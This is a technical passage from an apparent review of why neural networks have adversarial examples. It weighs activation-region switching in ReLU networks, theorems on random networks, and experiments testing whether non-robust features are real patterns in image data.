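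K = W₂D₂W₁D₁W₀ and c = b₂ + W₂D₂b₁ + W₂D₂W₁D₁b₀,

where the Ws are weight matrices and the bs are the layers' constants. When a unit switches, one entry of D₁ or D₂ changes, which adds or removes every path from input to output that runs through that unit.

A first-layer unit with weights w and constant b switches on the flat surface where w·x + b = 0. The Euclidean distance from an input to that surface is

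|w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂.

For an ℓ∞ budget, dividing the size of the pre-activation by ‖w‖₁ instead of ‖w‖₂ gives the smallest change per input value that can switch the unit. A hidden unit with the 3,072 weights of ±0.01 used earlier and a pre-activation of 0.5 is 0.90 away from its switching surface in Euclidean distance, and about four brightness steps away in the ℓ∞ norm. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can switch any unit with these weights whose pre-activation is between −0.96 and 0.96.

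Random noise of the same size shifts the pre-activation by only about 0.017. If pre-activations across a layer follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, this noise switches about 0.5% of the units. An attacker could switch any one of about two thirds of the units by targeting it, but only one at a time, because each unit needs its own pattern of changes. An attack on the class score doesn't target specific units, and we can't work out from the distance formula alone how many it switches.

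The switching surfaces of deeper units can bend where they meet an earlier unit's wall. As *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) notes, each unit computes a fixed linear function within a region. When an earlier unit switches, that function can change. Suppose that two first-layer units compute ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂), and that a second-layer unit has the pre-activation

z = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1.

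Where both first-layer units are on, the surface z = 0 is the sloping line x₁ + x₂ = 1. Where x₂ is negative, its unit is off, and the surface is the vertical line x₁ = 1. Where x₁ is negative, the surface is the horizontal line x₂ = 1. The surface therefore has corners at (0, 1) and (1, 0), where a first-layer unit switches on or off.

The distance formula can be wrong for such a surface. At the input (2, 0.1), extending the local slope of z gives a straight line at a distance of 1.1/√2, or about 0.78. But the nearest point on that line has a negative x₂, so it lies in another region, where the surface no longer follows the line. The actual distance to the surface is about 1.0.

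### Two networks with one hidden unit

Two very small networks show that switching can be irrelevant to an error or entirely responsible for it. In both, z is the input, and a positive score means class +1.

Network A has the score ReLU(z) − 2. An attacker lowers z from 3 to 1.5, and the score falls from 1 to −0.5. The answer changes at z = 2, but the unit stays on the whole time. The slope at the starting point is 1, so the attacker can use the gradient to work out both which way to move z and how far.

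Network B has the score 1 − 4·ReLU(z − 0.2). An attacker raises z from 0 to 0.5. The unit turns on at z = 0.2, and the score then falls from 1 to −0.2, crossing zero at z = 0.45. If the unit had stayed off, the score would have stayed at 1, so the switching causes the error here. The gradient at the starting point is zero, so the fast gradient sign method has no direction to follow. Projected gradient descent can still succeed if it starts at a random point within the budget. With a budget of 0.5, it has a 30% chance of starting where the unit is on, and otherwise it stays at its starting point because the gradient there is zero.

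Real networks can combine the two mechanisms. Along a straight path from x to x + δ, the score of a ReLU network changes by

f(x + δ) − f(x) = ∇f(x)·δ + Σ (1 − tᵢ)·sᵢ.

The first term is the change that would occur if the slope kept its starting value. The sum runs over the region crossings on the path, where tᵢ is the fraction of the path covered before crossing i and sᵢ is the resulting change in slope, measured per full length of the path. For Network A, the first term is −1.5 and the sum is 0. For Network B, the first term is 0 and the sum is (1 − 0.4) × (−2) = −1.2.

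The formula shows that the number of crossings alone does not determine their effect on the output. A crossing matters more if it comes early and changes the slope a lot. A single crossing can change the answer, and hundreds of crossings can cancel out if their effects are small and in both directions.

It also suggests a test that compares the network with a frozen copy, in which every unit keeps the on or off state it had for the original input. Both networks receive the perturbed input.

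| Frozen copy | Real network | Role of switching |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changes | Answer changes | Not needed for the error (Network A) |
| Answer stays | Answer changes | Cause of the error (Network B) |
| Answer changes | Answer stays | Prevents an error |

The test is cheap, because the frozen copy's score is just f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ. With many classes, it takes one gradient per class.

### Random networks

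The clearest evidence against switching as a general cause comes from theorems about networks with random weights. Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved that gradient descent, run for many steps, finds adversarial examples for random ReLU networks if each layer is much narrower than the one before. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved that one step is enough for two-layer networks, even when the hidden layer is far wider than the input.

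Their network has k hidden units and d inputs, and computes

f(x) = (1/√k) · Σ aᵢ·ReLU(wᵢ·x).

Each weight vector wᵢ is random with a length of about 1, each aᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the input has length √d. The proof rests on three facts, each of which holds with high probability:

- The score is no larger than a constant, however many inputs or units there are, because the random signs make most of the terms cancel.
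- The gradient is not small. About half the units are on, which gives it a typical length of about 0.7.
- The gradient hardly changes within a distance that is small compared with √d.

If the score is positive, a step of length s against the gradient lowers it by at least s(G − C), where G is the gradient's length and C is the largest change in the gradient within that distance. The score is at most a constant and G − C is at least a positive constant, so a step of constant length makes the score negative. The input has length √d, where d is its dimension, or about 55 for a CIFAR-10-sized input. The step is therefore a small fraction of the input's length, and this fraction shrinks as d grows.

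Switching comes into the third fact, because the gradient of a ReLU network changes only when units switch. Bubeck and colleagues showed that a perturbation of length R, chosen without knowledge of the weights, switches a given unit with probability at most

R·√(2 ln d / d) + 1/d.

For R = 1 and d = 3,072 this is about 7%, but the exact probability for a random direction is only about 0.6%. In a network with 10,000 hidden units, such a perturbation would switch nearly 60 of them. Each switch adds a short vector to the gradient or removes one. These vectors point in random directions, so their sum has a length of only about 0.075, roughly a tenth of the gradient's length. The network therefore still behaves almost linearly, even though the perturbation crosses dozens of region boundaries.

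An attacker knows the weights, so the proof has to cover every perturbation up to length R. It checks a fine grid of perturbations and bounds how much the gradient can change between them. The resulting bound is loose. With 3,072 inputs and a million hidden units, it allows the gradient to change by many times its own length, so the theorem guarantees nothing at that size. The theorem describes what happens as the dimension becomes very large.

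In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) extend the result to deeper networks. They write the difference between the gradients at two inputs as a sum with one term per layer. Each term contains the difference between that layer's two on/off matrices, so it is zero if none of the layer's units switch. They show that the sum is small compared with the gradient. The result requires the number of layers to stay fixed as the dimension grows. If depth grows fast enough with the dimension, a random network's output becomes almost constant, and there are no adversarial examples.

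Both proofs limit how wide the layers can be. Montanari and Wu (2023) removed this limit in *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations* and also allowed many other activation functions. Their proof requires the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, the direction the attacker moves, rather than in every direction around the input. They also mention a case in which no small perturbation works. If every unit needs a pre-activation above 1 to turn on and the input has a small norm, all the units start off. The network is then flat around the input, as in Network B, but the nearest point where a unit turns on is too far away for a small perturbation to reach.

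The theorems apply to networks with random weights, which have not learned anything from data. They show that adversarial examples can arise without any pattern in the data and without switching playing an important role, but the argument depends on the effects of the switched units cancelling out. In a trained network, units that respond to the same pattern may switch together and push the score in the same direction. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks remain nearly linear.

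Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, analysed partly trained networks, in which the first layer is random and only the output layer is trained. When the numbers of inputs, units and training examples are all large, the error under attack is the same as that of a linear model whose features have matching correlations. Simulations with 100 inputs and 300 training examples agreed closely with the theory. This setting favours linearity, because the target was a linear function of the input plus noise and the hidden units were not trained.

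*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves that, for data in a linear subspace of the input space, a perturbation no longer than a constant times the network's output can reverse the output's sign. One condition is that a fixed fraction of the units are already on and have output weights of the right sign. The fewer such units there are, the longer the perturbation may have to be. As in Network A, the attack relies on units that are on from the start.

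### Evidence from trained networks

Some results on trained networks also favour the starting slope. The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues uses only this slope, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that it predicted vulnerability to very small perturbations almost exactly. In *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) found that perturbations from a ten-step attack on a seven-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 lined up closely with the directions that the network's local affine map stretches most. The map at the original picture therefore contains much of the information that an attacker needs.

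The same experiments show that the map changes. Roth and colleagues moved the input away from each picture in random and adversarial directions and compared the activations in the next-to-last layer with the original map's predictions. The activations departed from these predictions much more in ordinarily trained networks than in adversarially trained ones. In the ordinarily trained networks, the largest stretching factor also rose with distance from the picture. Only switching units on or off can change the map, so the region crossings must have made these networks more sensitive than they were at the picture itself.

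Multi-step attacks provide another kind of evidence. If no unit could switch within an ℓ∞ budget, a two-class ReLU network would be affine over the whole allowed set, and the one-step attack would be the strongest possible. Bubeck and colleagues, citing Mądry and colleagues, point out that networks trained to resist one-step attacks can still fail against multi-step attacks. For a two-class network, such a failure would mean that some units switch within the budget and that the change in slope matters. The same argument works with more classes if the one-step attack tries each wrong class in turn. But these networks were trained specifically to resist one-step attacks, so they may depend on switching more than ordinary networks do.

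Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, counted crossings with an algorithm that finds every point on a straight line between two inputs where the network changes from one affine piece to another. They applied it to the line from a test image to a version that the fast gradient sign method had altered enough to change the network's answer, and to the line from the same image to a version with a random perturbation of the same size. The ratios below are for one of their two datasets.

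| Training | Median ratio of pieces, attack to random | Middle half of images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.36 | 0.99 to 1.76 |
| Adversarial (projected gradient descent) | 1.22 | 0.97 to 1.51 |
| DiffAI (training with provable bounds) | 0.98 | 0.92 to 1.38 |

Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that an image and its adversarial version lie in different linear regions, which contradicts the strictest form of the linear explanation. In the median case, though, a random perturbation passed through nearly three quarters as many regions as the successful attack. Random perturbations of this size rarely change a network's answer, so the number of regions crossed cannot be what makes a perturbation harmful.

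They recognised that the linear explanation needs only a roughly constant slope, so they also compared the gradient at the image with the gradients along the attack line. The average difference was more than 250%. This is a serious problem for the idea that trained networks are linear near the data, but it doesn't measure how far the score departed from the linear prediction. Only the part of the gradient that points along the perturbation affects the score. If that part stays the same, the score falls exactly as the starting slope predicts, even if the rest of the gradient changes by two and a half times the original gradient's length. The comparison therefore doesn't show how often the frozen copy would have made the same error.

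Many crossings have little effect on their own. In another experiment, Sotoudeh and Thakur averaged the gradient along lines from a black picture to CIFAR-10 test pictures, a standard way to estimate how much each pixel contributes to a network's answer. An exact calculation needs one gradient per affine piece, and the average number of pieces per line ranged from 2,583 to 14,065 across three convolutional networks. But between 137 and 269 evenly spaced gradients were enough to come within 5% of the exact result, excluding some pictures that needed more than 1,000, so most pieces could be skipped with little loss of accuracy.

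A pilot study in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* is consistent with this. It counted the units of a VGG network that changed state under attack, together with changes in the values that pooling layers selected, and compared the change in the class scores with the change in the whole local affine map. Among attacks that changed the scores by similar amounts, those that switched more units tended to have a smaller score change relative to the change in the map, with correlations between −0.30 and −0.34 for three attacks. Much of the switching probably rearranges the local map in ways that cancel out in the scores. The study did not control directly for perturbation size, and it presents the mechanism as a conjecture.

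In the same paper's test of 54 very large perturbations, switching prevented the predicted error every time, so the test belongs in the last row of the frozen-copy table. Running the frozen-copy test on successful attacks within a standard budget would test much more directly whether switching causes the error.

*A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (2018) searches for errors inside chosen regions. The network is affine within each region, which makes it easy to compute the smallest perturbation that ends there with a wrong answer. Some regions contain no such point because the decision boundary does not pass through them, so the attack tries several. Its success does not show how often the input's own region would have been enough, but the same calculation, limited to that region, could be used to check this for each input.

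The curvature of the decision boundary is a more indirect measure of nonlinearity. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured it for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The boundary was more curved between a test image and its adversarial version than between two test images, and more curved along adversarial directions than along random ones. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter. In a pure ReLU network, the boundary can bend only where a unit switches on or off, so these results fit the idea that attacks move inputs into strongly nonlinear regions.

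However, the boundary of the ordinarily trained networks tended to bend away from the image, so it is hard to argue that the bending brings the boundary so close.

### Larger regions and greater robustness

If switching causes adversarial errors, networks with larger activation regions should be harder to attack, and several studies have found this association. Over the same change in input, Sotoudeh and Thakur counted up to five times fewer affine pieces in networks trained for robustness than in ordinary ones. Roth and colleagues found that adversarial training enlarged the activation regions around test images but left regions far from the data about the same size.

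Roth and colleagues also tried a training method that penalizes the local affine map's largest stretching factor at each training image. The method uses no adversarial examples and does not target region size. The resulting networks were as robust as adversarially trained ones, and their regions were also larger.

Larger activation regions and robustness may go together because smaller slopes produce both. A unit's distance from its switching surface is its pre-activation divided by the slope of that pre-activation with respect to the input. Training that lowers slopes throughout the network therefore puts the switching surfaces further away, and it also makes the class scores harder to change. Larger regions would then accompany robustness without causing it.

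Ordinary training can also enlarge linear regions. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) reports that the number of training examples with only one linear region around them almost always grew until training converged. Ordinarily trained networks are still easy to attack, and so are linear classifiers, which have one region that covers the whole input space.

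Other researchers have tracked the boundaries between activation regions over much longer training runs. They use a measure called local complexity, which *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* describes in detail. To compute it, they take points around an input, at a small fixed distance in both directions along several perpendicular lines, and run them through the network. Local complexity is the number of units, summed over all layers, whose pre-activation is positive for some of these points and negative for others. Each such unit has a switching surface that passes between the points.

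According to that paper, Humayun and colleagues found in 2024 that local complexity falls, rises and then falls again during training. The network begins to resist attacks during the second fall, which comes long after it has learned to classify ordinary test inputs. They called the late movement of switching surfaces away from the data "region migration", and observed the pattern in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and a small language model.

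This late change does not necessarily conflict with the finding by Pérez-Corral and colleagues that activation patterns settled about three times earlier in training than the weights did. They recorded whether units were on or off for a fixed set of inputs, and a switching surface far from those inputs can move without changing any unit's state for them. Their runs were also much shorter, with at most 30 passes through the data for some of the networks.

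*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations* proposes a cause for region migration. In many networks, a few activations are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. If one activation dominates a layer's input and every unit in that layer has a large enough weight on it, it pushes all their pre-activations far from zero. The paper proves that such an activation, if large enough, keeps the input at least any chosen distance from every switching surface in the layer.

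To test this, the researchers zeroed the largest activations in three trained networks and, for comparison, the same number of randomly chosen activations. ViT Tiny is an image classifier, and the other two are language models. "Unchanged" is the share of predictions, correct or not, that stayed the same under attack.

| Network | Activations set to zero | Accuracy | Unchanged | Local complexity |
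|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny | none | 71.9% | 39.8% | 47.6 |
| | 4 largest | 59.4% | 21.9% | 62.0 |
| | 4 random | 71.7% | 38.8% | 47.2 |
| GPT | none | 63.5% | 59.4% | 11.7 |
| | 4 largest | 26.0% | 2.0% | 43.1 |
| | 4 random | 63.7% | 57.3% | 11.6 |
| Pythia 160M | none | 41.2% | 6.6% | 2,483 |
| | 6 largest | 21.1% | 1.0% | 3,256 |
| | 6 random | 40.6% | 6.1% | 2,518 |

The comparison with random activations is good evidence that the largest activations keep the switching surfaces away from the data, but weaker evidence that this distance protects the network. Removing the largest activations also cut accuracy sharply, so the damaged networks may have become less stable for other reasons. Networks of this kind also usually rescale the values in each layer to a standard size, so a huge activation shrinks all the others. Removing it would make the network respond more strongly to its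 input even if no unit switched. The paper describes robustness as co-occurring with large activations and region migration.

### Cause, accompaniment or measure

Changing region size while keeping the slopes the same would separate these possibilities, and so would applying the frozen-copy test to ordinary attacks. For now, the evidence does not support region crossing as the general cause of adversarial errors. Region crossing usually accompanies an attack on a deep network, because a perturbation that moves thousands of pre-activations will nearly always push some of them past zero. It may still be decisive in particular cases, as in Network B, and the rise in sensitivity that Roth and colleagues measured suggests that it often makes an attack more effective.

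Region crossings are also useful as a rough measure of nonlinearity if each one is weighted by how much it changes the slope along the attacker's path. The explanation's fourth claim should be about the decision boundary rather than switching points, because every successful attack must cross that boundary. An attacker can reach it by weakening units that stay on, by turning units on or off, or by doing both.

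## Are non-robust features real patterns in the data?

Networks with random weights have adversarial examples even though they have learned nothing, so a successful attack doesn't prove that the attacker exploited a pattern in the data. The first claim in the chain, that the data contain predictive patterns which a small perturbation can reverse, needs separate evidence. Ilyas and colleagues looked for it by changing the training pictures but not the training method. If non-robust features are real, removing them from the pictures should make an ordinarily trained network harder to attack, and a network that has only non-robust features to learn from should be able to classify new, unaltered pictures.

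*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) describes two possible worlds. In World 1, an adversarial perturbation exploits a sensitivity that doesn't help the classifier on natural images. In World 2, the perturbation reverses features that do help. A network that learned only from perturbations would fail on natural images in World 1 but do well in World 2.

### Removing non-robust features from the pictures

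Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt each CIFAR-10 training picture x, with label y, using the features g(x) of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a residual network with 50 layers. These features are the activations in the network's next-to-last layer.

1. Pick another training picture x₀ at random, whatever its label.
2. Starting from x₀, adjust the pixels by gradient descent to make ‖g(xᵣ) − g(x)‖₂ as small as possible, where xᵣ is the adjusted picture. This took 1,000 steps.
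3. Add xᵣ to the new training set with the label y.

The robust network's features have nearly the same values for xᵣ as for x, so they still predict the label y. All other features should keep their values from x₀, which are unrelated to y. That they keep these values is an assumption, because nobody can list the other features and gradient descent may change some of them.

As a control, the team repeated the procedure with the features of an ordinarily trained network. The table shows the accuracy of networks trained on each set on the original test pictures. Attack budgets are in the ℓ2 norm.

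| Training pictures | Training method | No attack | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Rebuilt from robust network | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt from ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Changing only the pictures raised accuracy under the weaker attack from about 4% to 48%. The control shows that rebuilding the pictures does not by itself make a network robust. Attacks with up to 2,500 steps lowered the accuracy by no more than two percentage points. Other architectures showed the same pattern, so the rebuilt pictures do not simply encode the first network's weights.

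Training on the rebuilt set still produces a much less robust network than adversarial training does. Ilyas and colleagues traced the shortfall at ε = 0.25 to two causes of similar size. Accuracy under attack fell from 77% on the rebuilt training pictures to 62% on unseen pictures rebuilt in the same way, because the network generalized imperfectly. It fell further to 48% on ordinary test pictures, because these differ from the rebuilt ones.

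Later tests found that the robustness was real but limited. In a replication by Crawford and colleagues, a network trained on the rebuilt set classified 42.2% of pictures correctly under an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255, but only 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network reached 61.6%. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. They measured accuracy of about 19% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, close to the original figure, and about 12% at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Without random flips and crops during training, these fell to about 8% and 4%.

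Li and colleagues conclude that the data cannot be the only source of vulnerability. Crawford and colleagues propose instead that the rebuilt pictures still contain non-robust features. At 8/255, most of the successful attacks on the new network also strongly changed the outputs of networks trained the same way from different random starting weights, which suggests that the attacks exploited something in the data. The team then rebuilt the pictures again using the new network's features. The results looked like the starting pictures x₀, as they do when the features come from an ordinary network. If robust features are partly made of non-robust ones, a training set cannot keep the robust features without keeping some non-robust ones. The experiment therefore shows that the training data strongly affect robustness, but it doesn't cleanly separate the two kinds of feature.

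### Learning from perturbations

The relabelling experiments test more directly whether non-robust features are useful. Ilyas and colleagues took each training picture, chose a target class t, and perturbed the picture with 100 steps of projected gradient descent to make an ordinary network classify it as t. They then labelled the perturbed picture t. The perturbation had an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.5, so a person still sees the original object and thinks the label is wrong.

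They built one set with random targets and another with fixed targets, where every picture of a class gets the label of the next class in the list. They then trained new networks on each set in the ordinary way and tested them on unaltered pictures with correct labels. They repeated the experiment with a budget of 3 on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts some of ImageNet's animal pictures into nine groups.

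| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Restricted ImageNet is less balanced, because dogs account for 118 of its 203 original classes. If the pictures are spread evenly over those classes, a classifier that always predicted "dog" would be right more than half the time. But a network could not learn this strategy from the relabelled sets, because random targets make every label equally common and fixed targets give the dog pictures another group's label.

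Crawford and colleagues replicated the CIFAR-10 results, reaching 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. The original networks reached 55% and 44% on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set, so their accuracy does not come from tuning to the old one.

### Why fixed targets give stronger evidence

The artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues helps explain the difference. The first input value is robust and matches the label 95% of the time, while the average of the weakly predictive values is not robust but matches the label 99.9% of the time.

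With two classes, a fixed target is always the opposite class. After the attack, the average of the weak values matches the new label 99.9% of the time. The first value still matches the old label 95% of the time, so it is opposite to the new one equally often. In training, a network can predict the new labels from either the average or the first value with its sign reversed. On unaltered inputs, the average gives the right answer 99.9% of the time and the reversed first value only 5% of the time, so accuracy on these inputs shows which one the network learned to use.

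In the fixed-target CIFAR-10 set, all pictures of one class, such as cats, have the same wrong label, so the visible object predicts the label perfectly. A network that learned this rule would get nearly every unaltered test picture wrong. Ilyas and colleagues therefore checked how often the network's answers matched the correct label and how often they matched the shifted label, that of the next class in the list. They also trained a network on fixed-target pictures perturbed using an adversarially trained network. Such perturbations should not contain strong non-robust features of the target class.

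| Network used to make the perturbations | Answers matching the correct label | Answers matching the shifted label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 5.8% | 65.5% |

The visible objects were equally informative in both training sets. The new network mostly learned the rule about visible objects when the perturbations came from the adversarially trained network. When they came from an ordinary network, it mostly learned from the perturbations, although a person can hardly see them. This result is the paper's best evidence that ordinary networks use non-robust features even when a robust alternative is available.

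### Could robust features have leaked in?

With random targets, the visible object should be unrelated to the label, but an attack also shifts robust features slightly, always towards the target. In the artificial task, an attack of size 0.06 raises the first input value's correlation with a random target from 0 to 0.06. This is tiny, but a network that gave the first value any positive weight could use it to classify 95% of unaltered inputs correctly. With fixed targets, the correlation only moves from −0.90 to −0.84, so the first value would still mislead the network.

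Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect on CIFAR-10 with ten features taken from a robust linear classifier. Because the features are linear, one can certify with a formula that they are robust to ℓ2 perturbations of 0.25. A new linear classifier that used only these features classified 23.5% of unaltered test images correctly after training on the random-target set, well above the 10% expected from guessing, but only 6.81% after training on the fixed-target set.

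Goh compares the 23.5% with an accuracy of 88%, but the 88% appears to be the Restricted ImageNet result, and the matching CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%. Leakage could therefore account for a larger share of the random-target result than Goh's comparison suggests. The 23.5% is also only a lower bound, since a deep network might pick up robust features that a linear one cannot.

Engstrom and colleagues accept the objection and say it was one of their main reasons for creating the fixed-target set. Goh found no leakage in that set and agrees that non-robust features plausibly explain most of the result from it.

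### Contrived features and copied errors

In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh looked for non-robust features that distinguish trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. Goh searched the data's singular vectors, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the pictures vary along them. Fine-grained patterns were both less useful and less robust than coarse ones, and no single direction stood out as useful but non-robust. However, Goh could construct such features in two ways. The first adds up many non-robust patterns, each with its sign chosen to agree with the label, much like averaging the weak values in the artificial task. The second uses the kind of mixture that exposed the flaw in the formal definition.

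Suppose a robust feature r has a usefulness of 0.9 and barely moves under attack. An independent feature u has a usefulness of 0, and an attacker can shift it by 2. The mixture (r + u)/√2 has a usefulness of 0.64, which falls to −0.78 under attack. It meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, although all of its predictive power comes from r.

The authors point out in their reply that, with fixed targets, the attack would shift u towards the new label and leave r attached to the old one. A new network would then learn to rely on u, which wouldn't help on unaltered pictures, and on r with the wrong sign, which would make it do worse than guessing. This argument holds only if the new network can weigh r and u separately. A network that could use only the mixture as a whole would still do well on unaltered pictures, but it is hard to see why several different architectures would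 all have this limitation.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argues that the relabelling experiments are a special case of learning from a model's errors. A network can also learn to classify correctly from a completely mislabelled training set of unaltered pictures.

In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues agree that one network passes its features on to another. Suppose a fairly accurate model associates green backgrounds with frogs and mislabels a horse in a field as a frog. A new network trained on this error may also learn to associate green with frogs, and will then recognise many real frogs because the association holds in the data. If the first network's perturbations reflected only its own quirks, training on them would not help the new network classify unaltered pictures.

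*Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* supports the view that non-robust features are real patterns in the data, with proofs for networks with one hidden layer trained on examples that are all perpendicular to one another. In this setting, adversarial perturbations contain enough information about the classes for a new network to generalise, even when the perturbations change only a few pixels.

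### Why adversarial examples transfer

An adversarial example made for one network often fools others. Non-robust features offer a simple explanation. If different networks learn similar non-robust features from similar data, an attacker who reverses those features for one network also reverses them for the others.

Ilyas and colleagues tested a prediction of this explanation. They trained five architectures on the fixed-target set, made with a ResNet-50, and measured their accuracy on unaltered pictures. They also trained the same architectures on ordinary data and counted how often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 fooled them. Architectures that were more accurate after training on the fixed-target set were also fooled more often after training on ordinary data. The pattern was similar when an attack counted as successful only if the network gave the attacker's chosen class.

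Five architectures are a small sample, and those that resemble ResNet-50 might score higher on both measures. However, accuracy on unaltered pictures would rise with that resemblance only if it included features that help to classify those pictures. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes adversarial examples that neither transfer nor teach a new network about the classes. Engstrom and colleagues add this result as another data point, and it fits the same trend.

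The non-robust features explanation does not attribute adversarial examples to the dataset alone. The data may contain useful patterns that only certain architectures can learn.

### Other ways of training

The training method may also determine which patterns a network uses. Li and colleagues argue that a feature is useful only if it helps under several training methods. They compared supervised training with three methods that learn from unlabelled pictures: contrastive learning, which matches altered copies of the same picture; masked image modelling, which fills in hidden patches; and diffusion models, which remove noise. After training a network with each of these three methods, they trained a linear classifier on its internal activations.

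One study trained models on images rebuilt from the features of either a robust network (the robust set) or an ordinary supervised network (the non-robust set). It divided the resulting accuracy by the accuracy after training on natural images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four training methods was 0.79 for the robust set and 0.31 for the non-robust set. On Tiny ImageNet, the non-robust set gave a ratio of 0.65 with supervised training but only 0.14 with a diffusion model.

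Non-robust features from a contrastive network were similarly specific to their training method. Training on them gave an accuracy of 60.0% with contrastive learning but only 18.7% with supervised learning. Adversarial examples also transferred well between three supervised architectures but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

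These results limit how widely non-robust features are useful, but they do not show that the patterns are missing from the data. Most of what is visible in each picture in the non-robust set comes from an unrelated starting picture. A method that learns without labels is unlikely to pick out a faint pattern there, even if that pattern predicts the class. The supervised results still need an explanation, and a real correlation between the pattern and the class would explain them. The transfer results suggest that networks share non-robust features mainly when they have learned in the same way.

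### Biomedical images

Most of this evidence comes from photographs of animals and everyday objects. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* repeats the random-target experiment on five datasets from the MedMNIST collection, including tissue samples, X-rays, ultrasound and CT scans. The researchers perturbed the images within an ℓ∞ bound of 4/255 and trained new convolutional networks on them. They measured balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight.

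On PathMNIST, a tissue dataset, the new network classified 59.24% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. On PneumoniaMNIST, it classified 81.62% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Its results on BreastMNIST, OctMNIST and OrganSMNIST were also well above chance.

The researchers also trained networks adversarially, to make them rely mainly on robust features. This lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 2 to 12 percentage points across the five datasets, but on most of them it raised accuracy on images with artificial corruptions such as blur, noise and changes in contrast.

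| Dataset and test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, unaltered | 88.55% | 76.08% |
| PathMNIST, corrupted | 24.89% | 45.78% |
| OctMNIST, unaltered | 82.90% | 72.60% |
| OctMNIST, corrupted | 27.72% | 60.90% |

The study extends the earlier findings to new kinds of images, but Goh's leakage objection applies because the targets were random. Its perturbations can also be larger, with a Euclidean size of up to 0.87 for colour images of the size used, compared with 0.5 in the original CIFAR-10 experiment, so more robust information could have leaked in. A fixed-target version would be more convincing. The drop in accuracy after adversarial training is separate evidence that non-robust features are useful, though adversarial training may also lower accuracy in other ways.

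### Misleading features in unaltered pictures

A pattern that predicts the class on average can still predict the wrong class for a particular image. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether non-robust features mislead ordinary networks on unaltered images. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

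| | Robust network right | Robust network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network right | 33,071 | 5,002 |
| Ordinary network wrong | 2,140 | 9,787 |

The Jammed Set consists of the 2,140 images that only the robust network classified correctly, or 4.28% of all the images. Across 17 robust networks with various architectures and training budgets, each compared with an ordinary network of the same architecture, this share ranged from about 3% to 5%.

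To test whether fine detail was causing these errors, Zhang and colleagues filtered it out. The ordinary network then correctly classified 31.8% of the jammed images, and still 85.1% of the images that both networks had originally got right. A stronger filter cut its accuracy to 23.7% on the 5,002 images that only the ordinary network had got right.

They also transplanted the fine detail of jammed images onto images that both networks classified correctly. Only 0.17% of the combined images received the jammed image's wrong label. The fine detail therefore seems to mislead only when combined with the rest of its original image.

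These tests do not prove that non-robust features caused all the errors in the Jammed Set. Any two networks disagree on some images, and the ordinary network misclassifies every image in the set by definition, so changing the images can only improve its score. Many of the images may lie close to a decision boundary. Cropping 2% from the edges moved 738 images out of the set and 873 others into it, which fits that explanation too.

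Which images are jammed also depends heavily on the network. Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between two Jammed Sets as the number of images in both, divided by the number in at least one. The overlap was typically below 0.15 between architectures, though unrelated sets of this size would overlap by only about 0.02. The overlap was between 0.40 and 0.47 for networks with the same architecture but different adversarial training budgets.

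The ordinary network correctly classifies 5,002 images that the robust network gets wrong, and the reverse is true of 2,140 images. This difference accounts for the ordinary network's lead of 5.7 percentage points. If the disagreements come mainly from non-robust features, the counts fit the definition of usefulness as an average, because the features help on more images than they hurt.

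## Which adversarial examples do non-robust features fail to explain?

Nakkiran repeated the fixed-target relabelling experiment with a different kind of adversarial example, and the new network learned nothing useful about the classes. The result shows that an attack can succeed without adding the predictive patterns that a standard attack added in the original experiments.

### Attacks that avoid shared patterns

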